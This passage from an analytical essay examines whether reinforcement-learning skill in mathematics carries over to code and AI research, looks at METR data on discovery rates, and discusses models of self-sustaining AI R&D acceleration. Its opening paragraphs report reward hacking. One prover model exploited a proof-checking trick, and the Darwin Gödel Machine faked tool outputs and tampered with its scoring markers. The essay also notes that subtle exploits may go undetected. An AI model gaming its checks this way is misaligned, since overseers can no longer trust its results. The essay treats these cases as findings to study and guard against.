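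This evidence is secondhand, and the review gives no rates for comparing weaker and stronger models on the same tasks. The small DeepSeek-Prover-V2 model used the `apply?` trick, but *LeanTree* suggests that the large one never learned it. Which tricks a model learns may therefore depend on what it happened to find in training as well as on how capable it is.

Researchers need to measure how often a model tries to exploit a check separately from how often it succeeds when it tries. Suppose better training cuts attempts from 10 percent of tasks to 4 percent, while greater skill raises the success rate from 20 to 80 percent. Successful exploits would rise from 2 to 3.2 percent of tasks. Subtle exploits are easier to miss, so a drop in detected cases could mean that the model behaves better or that it hides its exploits better.

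Whichever way the trend goes, developers can limit the damage by keeping the check where the system cannot change it. The same review describes the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites its own code and raised its score on SWE-bench from 20 to 50 percent. Its logs showed that it had faked the output of tools and tampered with markers used to score it. The review calls the result credible because the researchers kept verification outside the part the agent could edit. This separation protects against tampering, but not against flaws already in the check.

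## Whether skill trained on mathematics carries over to code and research

Even if the checks in AI research are poor, a model might do well there by using skills it learned where checks are good. Toner thinks rapid AI progress can continue only if developers can automatically grade many domains beyond mathematics and coding, or if gains in graded domains carry over substantially to the rest.

Three things can carry over from mathematics. A model may pick up general habits, such as checking its work, backtracking after a mistake or splitting a problem into parts. It may learn facts and techniques that are also useful in other fields, such as the combinatorics used in many programming problems. Or developers may apply the training method, with its many attempts and automatic rewards, to a new field. Only the habits and knowledge count as transfer of skill. Reusing the method requires new tasks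 and new checks, so its success is not evidence that practice in mathematics makes a model better at research.

### How to measure transfer

Researchers measure transfer by training a model on mathematics alone and testing it on other tasks. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this with the raw model Qwen3-14B-Base and about 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer. Another was trained by supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitated correct written solutions from a larger model. The table shows percentage scores on four mathematics tests, a programming test (LiveCodeBench) and four tests that need little reasoning, before and after training.

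| Test | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning | Relative gain from reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 | 328% |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 37.0 | 38.0 | 309% |
| MATH500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 | 45% |
| OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 25.0 | 33.8 | 21% |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 | 37% |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 | 182% |
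| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 | 9% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 | 1% |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 | 14% |

Huan and colleagues summarize such results with a transfer ratio:

transfer ratio = (average relative gain on the other tests) / (average relative gain on mathematics)

For reinforcement learning, the average relative gain is 176 percent on the four mathematics tests and 52 percent on the last four tests, so the ratio of the second gain to the first is about 29 percent. A negative ratio would mean that the training lowered scores on the last four tests.

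Most of that 29 percent comes from CoQA, and without it the ratio would be about 5 percent. For a second group of tests, which covers reasoning outside mathematics and includes LiveCodeBench, the same formula gives about 84 percent. That ratio falls to 15 percent without ACPBench, a multiple-choice planning test on which the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. Guessing among four options would score 25 percent, so the raw model was probably failing to answer in the expected form. Much of the measured transfer may therefore come from learning how to answer test questions.

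For code alone, the ratio is 21 percent when calculated from relative gains and 42 percent when calculated from gains in percentage points. The two differ because a low starting score, like the one on AIME, makes relative gains look large. A single transfer ratio therefore means little without the underlying scores.

The copy trained by imitation got almost as good at mathematics but worse at programming and at all four of the last tests. Its score of 2.3 percent on HaluEval is far below what guessing would get, so format probably matters here too. It also trained with a learning rate 50 times as high, which may explain some of the decline. But the pattern also appeared among 15 other reasoning models that Huan and colleagues compared. All nine trained by imitation got worse on tests that need little reasoning, while five of the six trained by reinforcement learning improved. Eight of the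 nine trained by imitation still improved at reasoning outside mathematics, so imitation doesn't always prevent transfer from one kind of reasoning to another.

### Between mathematics and code

*AceReason-Nemotron* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) started with models that had already learned to reason well by imitating DeepSeek's R1, so better formatting is a less likely explanation for their gains. Reinforcement learning on about 49,000 mathematics problems, with no code, raised LiveCodeBench scores from 37.6 to 44.4 for a model with 7 billion parameters and from 53.1 to 58.9 for one with 14 billion. The transfer ratios, using the two AIME tests to measure mathematics, are about 59 percent for the smaller model and 46 percent for the larger.

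Scores rose on every programming topic, and especially on mathematical ones such as counting, which suggests that both habits and shared knowledge carried over. On newer contest problems, from February to May 2025, the gains were only about half as large, at 3.5 and 3.0 points. Contamination is one possible reason. The models may have seen solutions to some older problems in their original training, and practice in reasoning may have helped them use what they remembered. The newer problems were also harder, which could explain the difference without contamination.

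Chen, Yang and colleagues trained their models on mathematics before code because mathematics answers were much faster to check. Checking 1,024 answers took about 4 seconds in mathematics and 552 seconds in code, since programs have to run against many test cases. Further training on code then added another 7.4 points for the smaller model and 2.5 for the larger one, so training on mathematics replaced only some of the slower training on code.

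Skill seems to carry over less well from code to mathematics than from mathematics to code. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) describes training small models to pick the best of several candidate answers. Training on mathematics also made them better at picking programs, but training on programs helped only slightly and unreliably with mathematics. The paper suggests this is partly because tests of programs are noisier than checks of mathematical answers. If so, practice on noisy machine-learning experiments may also produce skills that carry over less well.

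*Absolute Zero* tests transfer from code by training a model only on coding tasks that it sets itself. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) independently compared three of the resulting models with the models they were trained from. On code, the 3-billion-parameter model lost 6 points, while the 7-billion and 14-billion models gained 30 and 25. On everything else, including mathematics, the 3-billion model gained 3 points, the 7-billion model lost 23 and the 14-billion model gained 24. Such large differences between model sizes suggest that the scores depend heavily on something other than reasoning, such as how well each starting model followed the test's format.

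Hu and colleagues also report that models trained only on code gained more on mathematics (15.4 points) than on code (9.5 points). But three of those five models come from *Absolute Zero*, so the averages have the same problem. In Hu and colleagues' own controlled experiment, transfer from mathematics to code was stronger and more consistent than the reverse.

These experiments mostly used mathematics problems with short final answers, and Chen, Yang and colleagues removed all proof questions from their data. The results therefore apply to mathematics that is checked by its final answer. Training on Lean proofs might carry over better or worse.

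### Where transfer breaks down

In a controlled experiment, Hu and colleagues trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, each on 40,000 problems from one area: mathematics, code, or questions that depend on knowledge. The copy trained on mathematics improved at mathematics and code but got worse on tests of law, finance and medicine. It lost an average of 1.8 points across the tests outside mathematics. A Llama model trained on the same mathematics problems gained 1.4 points outside mathematics, so the result depends on the starting model.

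The copy trained on knowledge questions improved at mathematics but got worse on the knowledge tests. Hu and colleagues attribute this to a lack of shared structure among such questions, since practice in finance, for example, helps little with law. Research judgment may also lack shared structure, so knowing when to give up on an optimizer may not help a researcher decide which alignment benchmark to trust. However, the experiment used a very small model, and larger ones may learn shared structure that it did not.

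In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained copies of two Qwen models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, on 3,000 examples from one of six areas of reasoning at a time. Scores in mathematics, code and science rose even when the training examples came from other areas. Scores on logic puzzles, questions about tables, and predicting a program's output rose substantially only when the models trained on that same area. Cheng and colleagues think this is because the models' original training text contained much more mathematics, code and science.

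Training on harder mathematics did not improve transfer to code. When Cheng and colleagues trained a model mainly on the harder problems instead of the full range, the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.8 to 21.7. But the score on HumanEval, a set of easy programming tasks, fell from 82.3 to 73.1, and the score on LiveCodeBench hardly changed. This counts against Wang's idea that models able to do the hardest mathematics will find easier fields straightforward. The evidence is modest, though, because accuracy on the easy tasks collapsed partway through training, which may mean that the run was unstable.

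#### Training on many domains at once

Developers who want broad skill can mix the domains. Training on a combined set of 18,000 examples, 3,000 from each of six areas, generally matched or beat training on one area alone. Cheng and colleagues then trained a 32-billion-parameter model on their full collection of 92,000 examples. It averaged 54.2 across 17 tests, compared with 47.5 for the best rival built on the same base model. That rival, trained mainly on mathematics, did better on AIME (47.5 to 34.9) but scored below 1 on a type of logic puzzle where the mixed model scored 45. The mixed model had been trained on such puzzles, so most of its advantage there comes from applying the same training method to them. Nemotron-CrossThink, another project that mixed domains, stayed within science, technology, engineering and mathematics, according to Cheng and colleagues.

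Mixing domains requires a usable reward for each one. For science questions, whose answers can take many forms, Cheng and colleagues used a small language model to judge whether each answer agreed with a reference answer. Because this judge was less reliable than their other checks, they filtered the science questions more strictly, and the last filter removed 89 percent of the remaining questions. Open-ended research has no reference answers, and Toner notes that developers have to find out for each kind of task whether a model's verdicts reflect what people care about.

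### New abilities or sharper old ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. The usual test is pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Suppose a model solves an easy problem in 30 percent of its attempts and a hard one in 2 percent. If training changes these rates to 90 percent and 0 percent, the average success rate per attempt rises from 16 to 45 percent. But average pass@128 falls from about 96 percent to 50 percent, because the model can no longer solve the hard problem.

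Yue and colleagues (2025) reported that training did not improve pass@*k* when *k* was large, and concluded that training adds no fundamentally new reasoning. Cheng and colleagues found that this depends on the task and the model. On AIME, their smaller trained model lost its lead over the raw model at 64 attempts, but their larger one stayed ahead. On the logic puzzles, both trained models solved problems that the raw models could not. The results also changed with how randomly the models chose their words, so pass@*k* is an imperfect measure of what a model can do.

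Chen, Yang and colleagues present stronger evidence for new abilities. After training on both mathematics and code, their 7-billion-parameter model still scored about 10 points higher than the starting model on recent programming problems, even with 1,024 attempts per problem. It also solved dozens of problems that the starting model had failed in all 64 attempts. This second result is weaker evidence, because a model that solves a problem 1 percent of the time has a 53 percent chance of failing 64 times in a row.

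The dispute matters for transfer because training can sharpen an ability only if the model already has some of it. If sharpening explains most of the gains, practice in mathematics should help most with work that is well represented in the original training text. Public code contains plenty of machine-learning engineering, but researchers rarely write down why they dropped an idea. Transfer would then improve engineering more than research judgment. This fits the experiment with unpublished papers, where agents handled the engineering but chose poor methods. Heavier direct training on engineering could produce the same result.

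### Longer tasks and research

Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, tested whether training on shorter coding tasks carries over to projects that take hours. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a very large open model, on 1,700 tasks written by experts. The reward was the share of hidden checks that the agent's work passed, or zero if the agent broke anything that already worked. This partial credit lets the model learn from a task even if all its attempts fail, as long as some pass more checks than others.

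| Benchmark | Tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% |

SWE-Marathon comes closest to AI research, because it includes some machine-learning engineering and gives agents up to 10 hours. The trained model completed four more of its 20 tasks than the untrained model, too few to show which kinds of work improved. Each score for the trained model comes from a single run, and Surge AI, which ran the experiment, was testing its own collection of tasks. Two measurements of the untrained model on DeepSWE differed by 4.5 points. Together, though, the gains are too large to be chance.

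Mehta and colleagues think the model mainly learned how to finish work. Before training, its typical failed attempt on DeepSWE already passed 86 percent of the tests for the requested feature. After training, it covered every requirement, protected existing behavior, and based its own tests on the instructions instead of the code it had just written. Researchers need these general habits too. However, Mehta and colleagues looked for them only in tasks the model had newly learned to solve, so their examples leave out cases where the habits didn't help.

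This is still transfer from code to code. The same group reports broader transfer in an earlier experiment, where training on office work with no software engineering raised a model's score on SWE-Bench Pro from 20.5 to 26.3 percent. Neither experiment shows that practice on checkable tasks makes models better at choosing research questions. Better checking habits might have helped the agents that wrote the two rejected papers, but nobody has tested that.

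Toner guesses that skill will transfer partially. She expects developers to find automatic grading for a few more domains, and the resulting models to generalize well enough to learn much of the rest from small, hand-curated datasets. These would have hundreds or thousands of examples per domain, about the size of Mehta and colleagues' set of 1,700 tasks. How much work this would take depends on how broad a domain can be. A single dataset might teach a model to act as a personal assistant, or booking flights and scheduling meetings might each need their own. Similarly, AI research might need one dataset for running a research project, or separate ones for choosing baselines, reading learning curves and abandoning unpromising approaches.

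#### What rankings of frontier models can show

A simpler way to look for transfer is to compare how models rank at mathematics and at research. On current evidence, the two rankings don't closely match. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5 are nearly tied on PutnamBench, but in Prime Intellect's speedrun experiment without internet access, Opus 5 closed far more of the gap to the claimed human record than GPT-5.5 did. GPT-5.6 Sol solved every problem on the 2026 IMO, yet it closed less of that gap than Kimi K3 did. These comparisons are rough because PutnamBench barely separates strong models any more and the software around the models differed.

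Even a perfect match between the rankings would be weak evidence of transfer, because AI companies train their models on mathematics, code and research tasks together. Suppose three companies use one, two and three units of computing power, and each divides its share equally between mathematics and research tasks. The company that uses the most will have the best model at both, even if training on one does not improve the other. To measure transfer, a developer would have to give one copy of a strong model extra training on mathematics, give a second copy the same amount of unrelated training, and have experts grade the research from both without knowing which copy produced it.

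## What the comparison predicts about the pace of AI research

People who agree on the facts about the Riemann proof still disagree about how much AI will speed up AI research. Yudkowsky expects the proof's methods to work on anything with a definite test, including AI research. In the post that Zvi reprints, he compares the proof to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 percent, which is not weapons-grade but might become so through the same process. Understanding AI also takes seriously the opposite view, that the skill is limited to abstract domains such as mathematics and coding.

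The two readings give different predictions about planning a wedding but largely the same ones about writing faster algorithms, which is an abstract task with a definite test. On either reading, people should already be finding better algorithms unusually fast.

### Discoveries in 2026

In August 2026, METR used public records of discoveries to check whether discovery had sped up around January 2026. It included discoveries that nobody credited to AI, because AI can also help people make discoveries. AI agents collected and analyzed the data, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain.

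Security flaws in software showed the sharpest change. The last column of the table converts the 2026 counts to an annual rate.

| Software | Flaws in 2025 | Flaws in 2026 | Linked to AI in 2026 | Rate compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL (data transfer) | 9 | 36 by June 24 | 15 | 8.3 times |
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 6 | 39 by August 5 | 18, and possibly 9 more | 10.9 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by August 4 | 37 | 2.8 times |
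| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by August 11 | 26 | 2.5 times |

Many of the extra flaws may matter little. According to figures METR quotes from the company VulnCheck, the number of known flaws grew by 45 percent in the first half of 2026, compared with the previous six months, while the number that attackers had exploited grew by only 10 percent. But attackers often take months or years to exploit a flaw, so that gap may narrow.

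METR found that mathematics had likely accelerated, but the change was harder to measure. Monthly preprints in combinatorics rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but a preprint isn't necessarily a discovery. A stricter measure is the number of famous open problems solved. AI helped solve three from published lists in 2026, including the Jacobian conjecture, which Alpöge and Claude disproved in three or more dimensions. METR calls this weak evidence. At the time, six of the seven Millennium Prize problems were still open. The Riemann proof and the Navier–Stokes results came later, so the same analysis would probably show a clearer acceleration today.

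METR also followed seven series of optimization records and found no clear acceleration in any of them.

| Series | What improves | Recent progress | AI's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoGPT speedrun | Training time of a small language model | Regular since September 2025, after months with little | Five small contributions |
| CIFAR-10 speedrun | Training time of an image classifier | Latest accepted record is 23 percent faster | Set that record |
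| Hutter Prize | Compression of a Wikipedia file | None since October 2023 | None |
| Gurobi | Speed of a program for scheduling and similar problems | Yearly gains of 13, 8.6, 13.1 and 0.6 percent from 2022 to 2025 | None credited |
| MIPLIB | Best solutions to a library of such problems | Largest waves in 2019 and 2020 | None stated |
| Stockfish | Strength of a chess program | About 50 rating points a year since 2013 | One patch, 0.6 percent faster |
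| Matrix-multiplication exponent | Theoretical number of steps | Last improved in 2024 | None |

This counts against the simplest version of Yudkowsky's claim, because all seven problems have a definite test. Developers can measure a change to Stockfish by playing thousands of games on one machine, yet Stockfish's progress did not speed up. But the seven series are weak evidence about AI research. Only the two speedruns measure how long it takes to train a neural network. The Hutter Prize and the exponent change too rarely to reveal a new trend, and Gurobi's figures stop in 2025.

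METR suggests four reasons why discovery might speed up in some fields and not in others:

- **Spending.** People may have spent much more on using language models to look for security flaws. Anthropic alone announced up to $100 million in model credits for finding and fixing them.
- **Difficulty.** Some fields may be harder for language models, either by nature or because developers trained the models on them less.
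- **Secrecy.** AI companies may be finding better algorithms and not publishing them.
- **Data quality.** Where discoveries are hard to count, an acceleration is hard to see.

Secrecy could explain the lack of change in the speedruns, since an AI company gains from keeping a better training method to itself. It is a poor explanation for Stockfish, which is open source, and low spending seems more likely there. As of November 16, METR's *Notes* page listed no update to these figures.

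### Agents that pick the low-hanging fruit

Agents could also make real discoveries without changing the long-run trend. This is what happens in Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model once it includes people, who work more slowly than agents but can find every possible improvement instead of only a fraction *λ*. If a company spends *x* on people and *y* on agents, the share of improvements that remains is

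*λe*^(−*hx* − *ay*) + (1 − *λ*)*e*^(−*hx*),

where *h* and *a* are the rates at which people and agents find the improvements within their reach. The first term covers improvements that both can find, and the second covers those that only people can find. The table uses *λ* = 0.4, *h* = 0.1 and *a* = 1.

| Total spending | Left by agents alone | Left by people alone | Left by the best mix |
|---|---|---|---|
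| 1 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.11 |

After 5 units of spending, agents and people have done about equally well. After 10, people are far ahead, because the agents have run out of improvements they can find. The best mix spends the first ln[*λ*(*a* − *h*)/((1 − *λ*)*h*)]/*a* units on agents and the rest on people. Here that is ln 6, or about 1.8 units.

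Those 1.8 units reduce what remains by a third, which would have taken people about 4 units. But the saving comes only once, and after that each unit spent on people removes the same proportion of what remains as it did before agents were used. A graph of records over time would show one good month followed by the old trend. METR's optimization series would look roughly like this if agents had made a modest contribution.

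Cunningham and Shetty roughly estimate that an agent in March 2026 contributes the equivalent of between a week and a month of professional work to a well-studied problem. Running the agent again doesn't add another month, because it has already found what it can. For the same reason, METR (2026) expects an agent's expenditure horizon to be shorter on problems that other agents have already worked on.

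A stronger model brings a new jump by raising *λ*, the share of improvements that agents can reach. If the next model could reach 60 percent, agents alone could reduce what remains to 0.4 instead of 0.6. With frequent releases, a series of jumps could look like steady acceleration. If *λ* reached 1, the limit would disappear, and 5 units spent on agents would leave less than 1 percent.

Recent progress in mathematics is a reason not to assume that *λ* will rise slowly. Cunningham and Shetty quote Tao as saying that AI had helped solve about fifty Erdős problems, mostly the easiest, with some six hundred left. He thought the next big advance in models might let AI solve "a few more". A few months later, OpenAI released hundreds of results in one day, and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis followed. Tao had greatly underestimated how many more problems better models would solve.

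AI research may not follow the same path as theorem proving. Cunningham and Shetty suggest that agents can find relatively few of the possible improvements to pretraining, because testing whether a change works at scale is expensive. They expect agents to do better at improving prompts and the software around a model, where each test costs little.

### When faster research would sustain itself

Agents that improve AI also improve their successors. In Cunningham and Shetty's model, this process sustains itself if each increase in the agents' reach, *λ*, lets them find enough new improvements to produce a larger increase. Suppose *λ* first increases by 0.05, and each increase leads to another 1.2 times as large. The next two increases are 0.06 and 0.072, and the increases keep growing until agents can find everything that people can. If each increase is instead 0.8 times as large as the last,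 they add up to at most 0.25.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive a similar condition and try to estimate it. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues without any growth in human labor or computing power. It occurs if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

1. The return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency doubles when a company needs half as much compute to train an equally capable model.
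2. The percentage by which research effort rises when AI capabilities rise by 1 percent.
3. The percentage by which capabilities rise when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 percent.

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at about 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. Gaining one ECI point requires improving efficiency by roughly 15 percent, so progress sustains itself if each extra point makes research at least 15 percent more productive.

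Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each extra point actually raises engineers' productivity by 9 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was still in doubt whether AI helped engineers. More recently, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is too high, but they also think the return on each extra point has been rising.

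The conclusion is sensitive to these inputs. The paper also cites an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold each year. If research effort still only triples, the return to research is ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1, and the threshold falls to about 7 percent. If the 9 percent figure is right, progress would then already be self-sustaining. But research effort may be growing faster than assumed, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI said that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. In a note for METR, two of the economists call their estimates very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

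An acceleration could also be narrow, with AI systems continuing to get better at improving algorithms but improving more slowly at most other work. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration. Yudkowsky would then be right about AI research, but models would still struggle with weddings, as others expect.

### Whether experiments set the pace

Research requires experiments as well as thinking, and AI may make thinking plentiful long before companies have enough chips to test all the resulting ideas. According to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs.

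How much this matters depends on whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Suppose AI gives a company ten times as much research labor but no more compute for experiments. In the table, *L* is labor and *E* is experimental compute, each relative to today's level.

| Can labor replace experiments? | Research effort | With ten times the labor | With unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
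| Fairly well | √(*LE*) | 3.2 times | No limit |
| Poorly | 2/(1/*L* + 1/*E*) | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| Not at all | The smaller of *L* and *E* | No change | No change |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to find out from changes in the relative prices of labor and compute, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

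Success in mathematics is weak evidence about this dispute, because a prover rarely has to wait for anything except its own computing and a quick check. The argument for a bottleneck is strongest for training methods that only help large models. As an extreme case, Cunningham and colleagues imagine that capabilities equal *T* times the smaller of *A* and *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. Once *A* exceeds *T*, better algorithms are useless until the company buys more chips. Past improvements do seem to have helped large models most, but perhaps only because companies kept buying chips and had little reason to look for methods that work without more of them.

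Better judgment might also reduce the number of experiments needed. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that leading contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun spent most of their time on ideas that did not work. An AI system that could predict which ideas would fail would make more progress with the same chips.

### Evidence from inside Anthropic

In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* gave outsiders some of the information missing from public records. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change, and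 it attributes most of the acceleration to AI.

The data include models that Anthropic has not released. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could have argued that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump. METR's August warning about secrecy was therefore justified for at least one company.

METR also saw no sign of significant bottlenecks ahead, which is directly relevant to the dispute over experiments. But readers cannot check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that revealing what drives the speedup would risk giving other developers a roadmap.

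Anthropic staff told METR that the company's strongest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Taken at face value, that doubling would pass Cunningham and colleagues' threshold of 15 percent per ECI point if the newer model were less than five points ahead of Mythos 5, since 2^(1/5) is about 1.15. But the figures come partly from informal Slack polls and describe only people's own work. Research effort also includes experiments, so its true gain is probably much smaller.

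Benchmark scores can exaggerate progress too. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports an acceleration on three of four measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. It found no acceleration on the fourth, in which models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, but it had little early data for this measure.

Anthropic's assessment changed within two months. In September, the *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic, 2026) reported that internal measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10 Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold in its safety policy for such a doubling. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than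 on observations of current ones. The policy allows this, but Anthropic has not published the forecasts behind the decision.

The doubling may have come earlier. Zinner reports that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from unpublished figures in Anthropic's August risk report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations still leaned toward thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July.

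### What forecasters missed

Hardly anyone expected a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 2026. The estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was in the 2040s in July and still 2035 a week before the announcement. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, gave a 10 percent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. Tao guessed 2050. According to Zvi, Claude gave a 0.05 percent chance of a proof within about 40 days and called anything above 0.5 percent "badly miscalibrated".

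Some of these forecasts were much worse than others. Events with a 10 percent chance happen one time in ten, and a central estimate of 2035 allows a small chance of 2026. If one person gives an event a 10 percent chance, another gives it 0.05 percent, and it happens, the evidence favors the first by 200 to 1. Anthropic's forecast may even have been right. In August, Anthropic wrote in *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) that it did not expect the techniques behind Claude's new result on zeta zeros to lead to a proof, and Alpöge traces his proof to a different argument.

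A reference class would not have helped much in predicting the Riemann proof. Mathematicians had solved one Millennium problem in 26 years, which suggests about a 4 percent chance of another in any given year, but almost all of that record came from people working without capable AI. The speed at which models were moving on to harder problems was more relevant, and the Riemann proof came only six months after OpenAI's result on the unit distance conjecture.

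Forecasters can also expect too much. METR quotes the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki, who predicted in August that AI would prove at least a million conjectures by the end of the year. By late November, newspapers were reporting hundreds of solved problems. After the Riemann proof, bettors raised their estimate of the chance that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 from 5 percent to more than 50. (That problem asks whether every puzzle whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.) Zvi considers the increase an overreaction.

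AI research should produce fewer overnight surprises than theorem proving, because a proof needs only one successful attempt, while the pace of research depends on thousands of tasks. A hundred independent attempts at a theorem, each with a 1 percent chance of success, have a 63 percent chance of producing a proof. But a company whose agents can complete 1 percent of its research tasks has hardly sped up. Research could still speed up suddenly if agents found a single idea as important as the Transformer.

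Forecasters have underestimated even this gradual change. According to Zvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Similar surprises are likely if the return on each new model keeps rising, because near the threshold, a small rise can turn an acceleration that would fade into one that sustains itself.

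Outsiders may also learn of such a change late. Mathematicians confirmed the Riemann proof the day after its release because they had the whole proof, but AI companies decide what to reveal about their research. The companies may also notice late. In October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. Zinner reports that Anthropic added a week later that this had already occurred.
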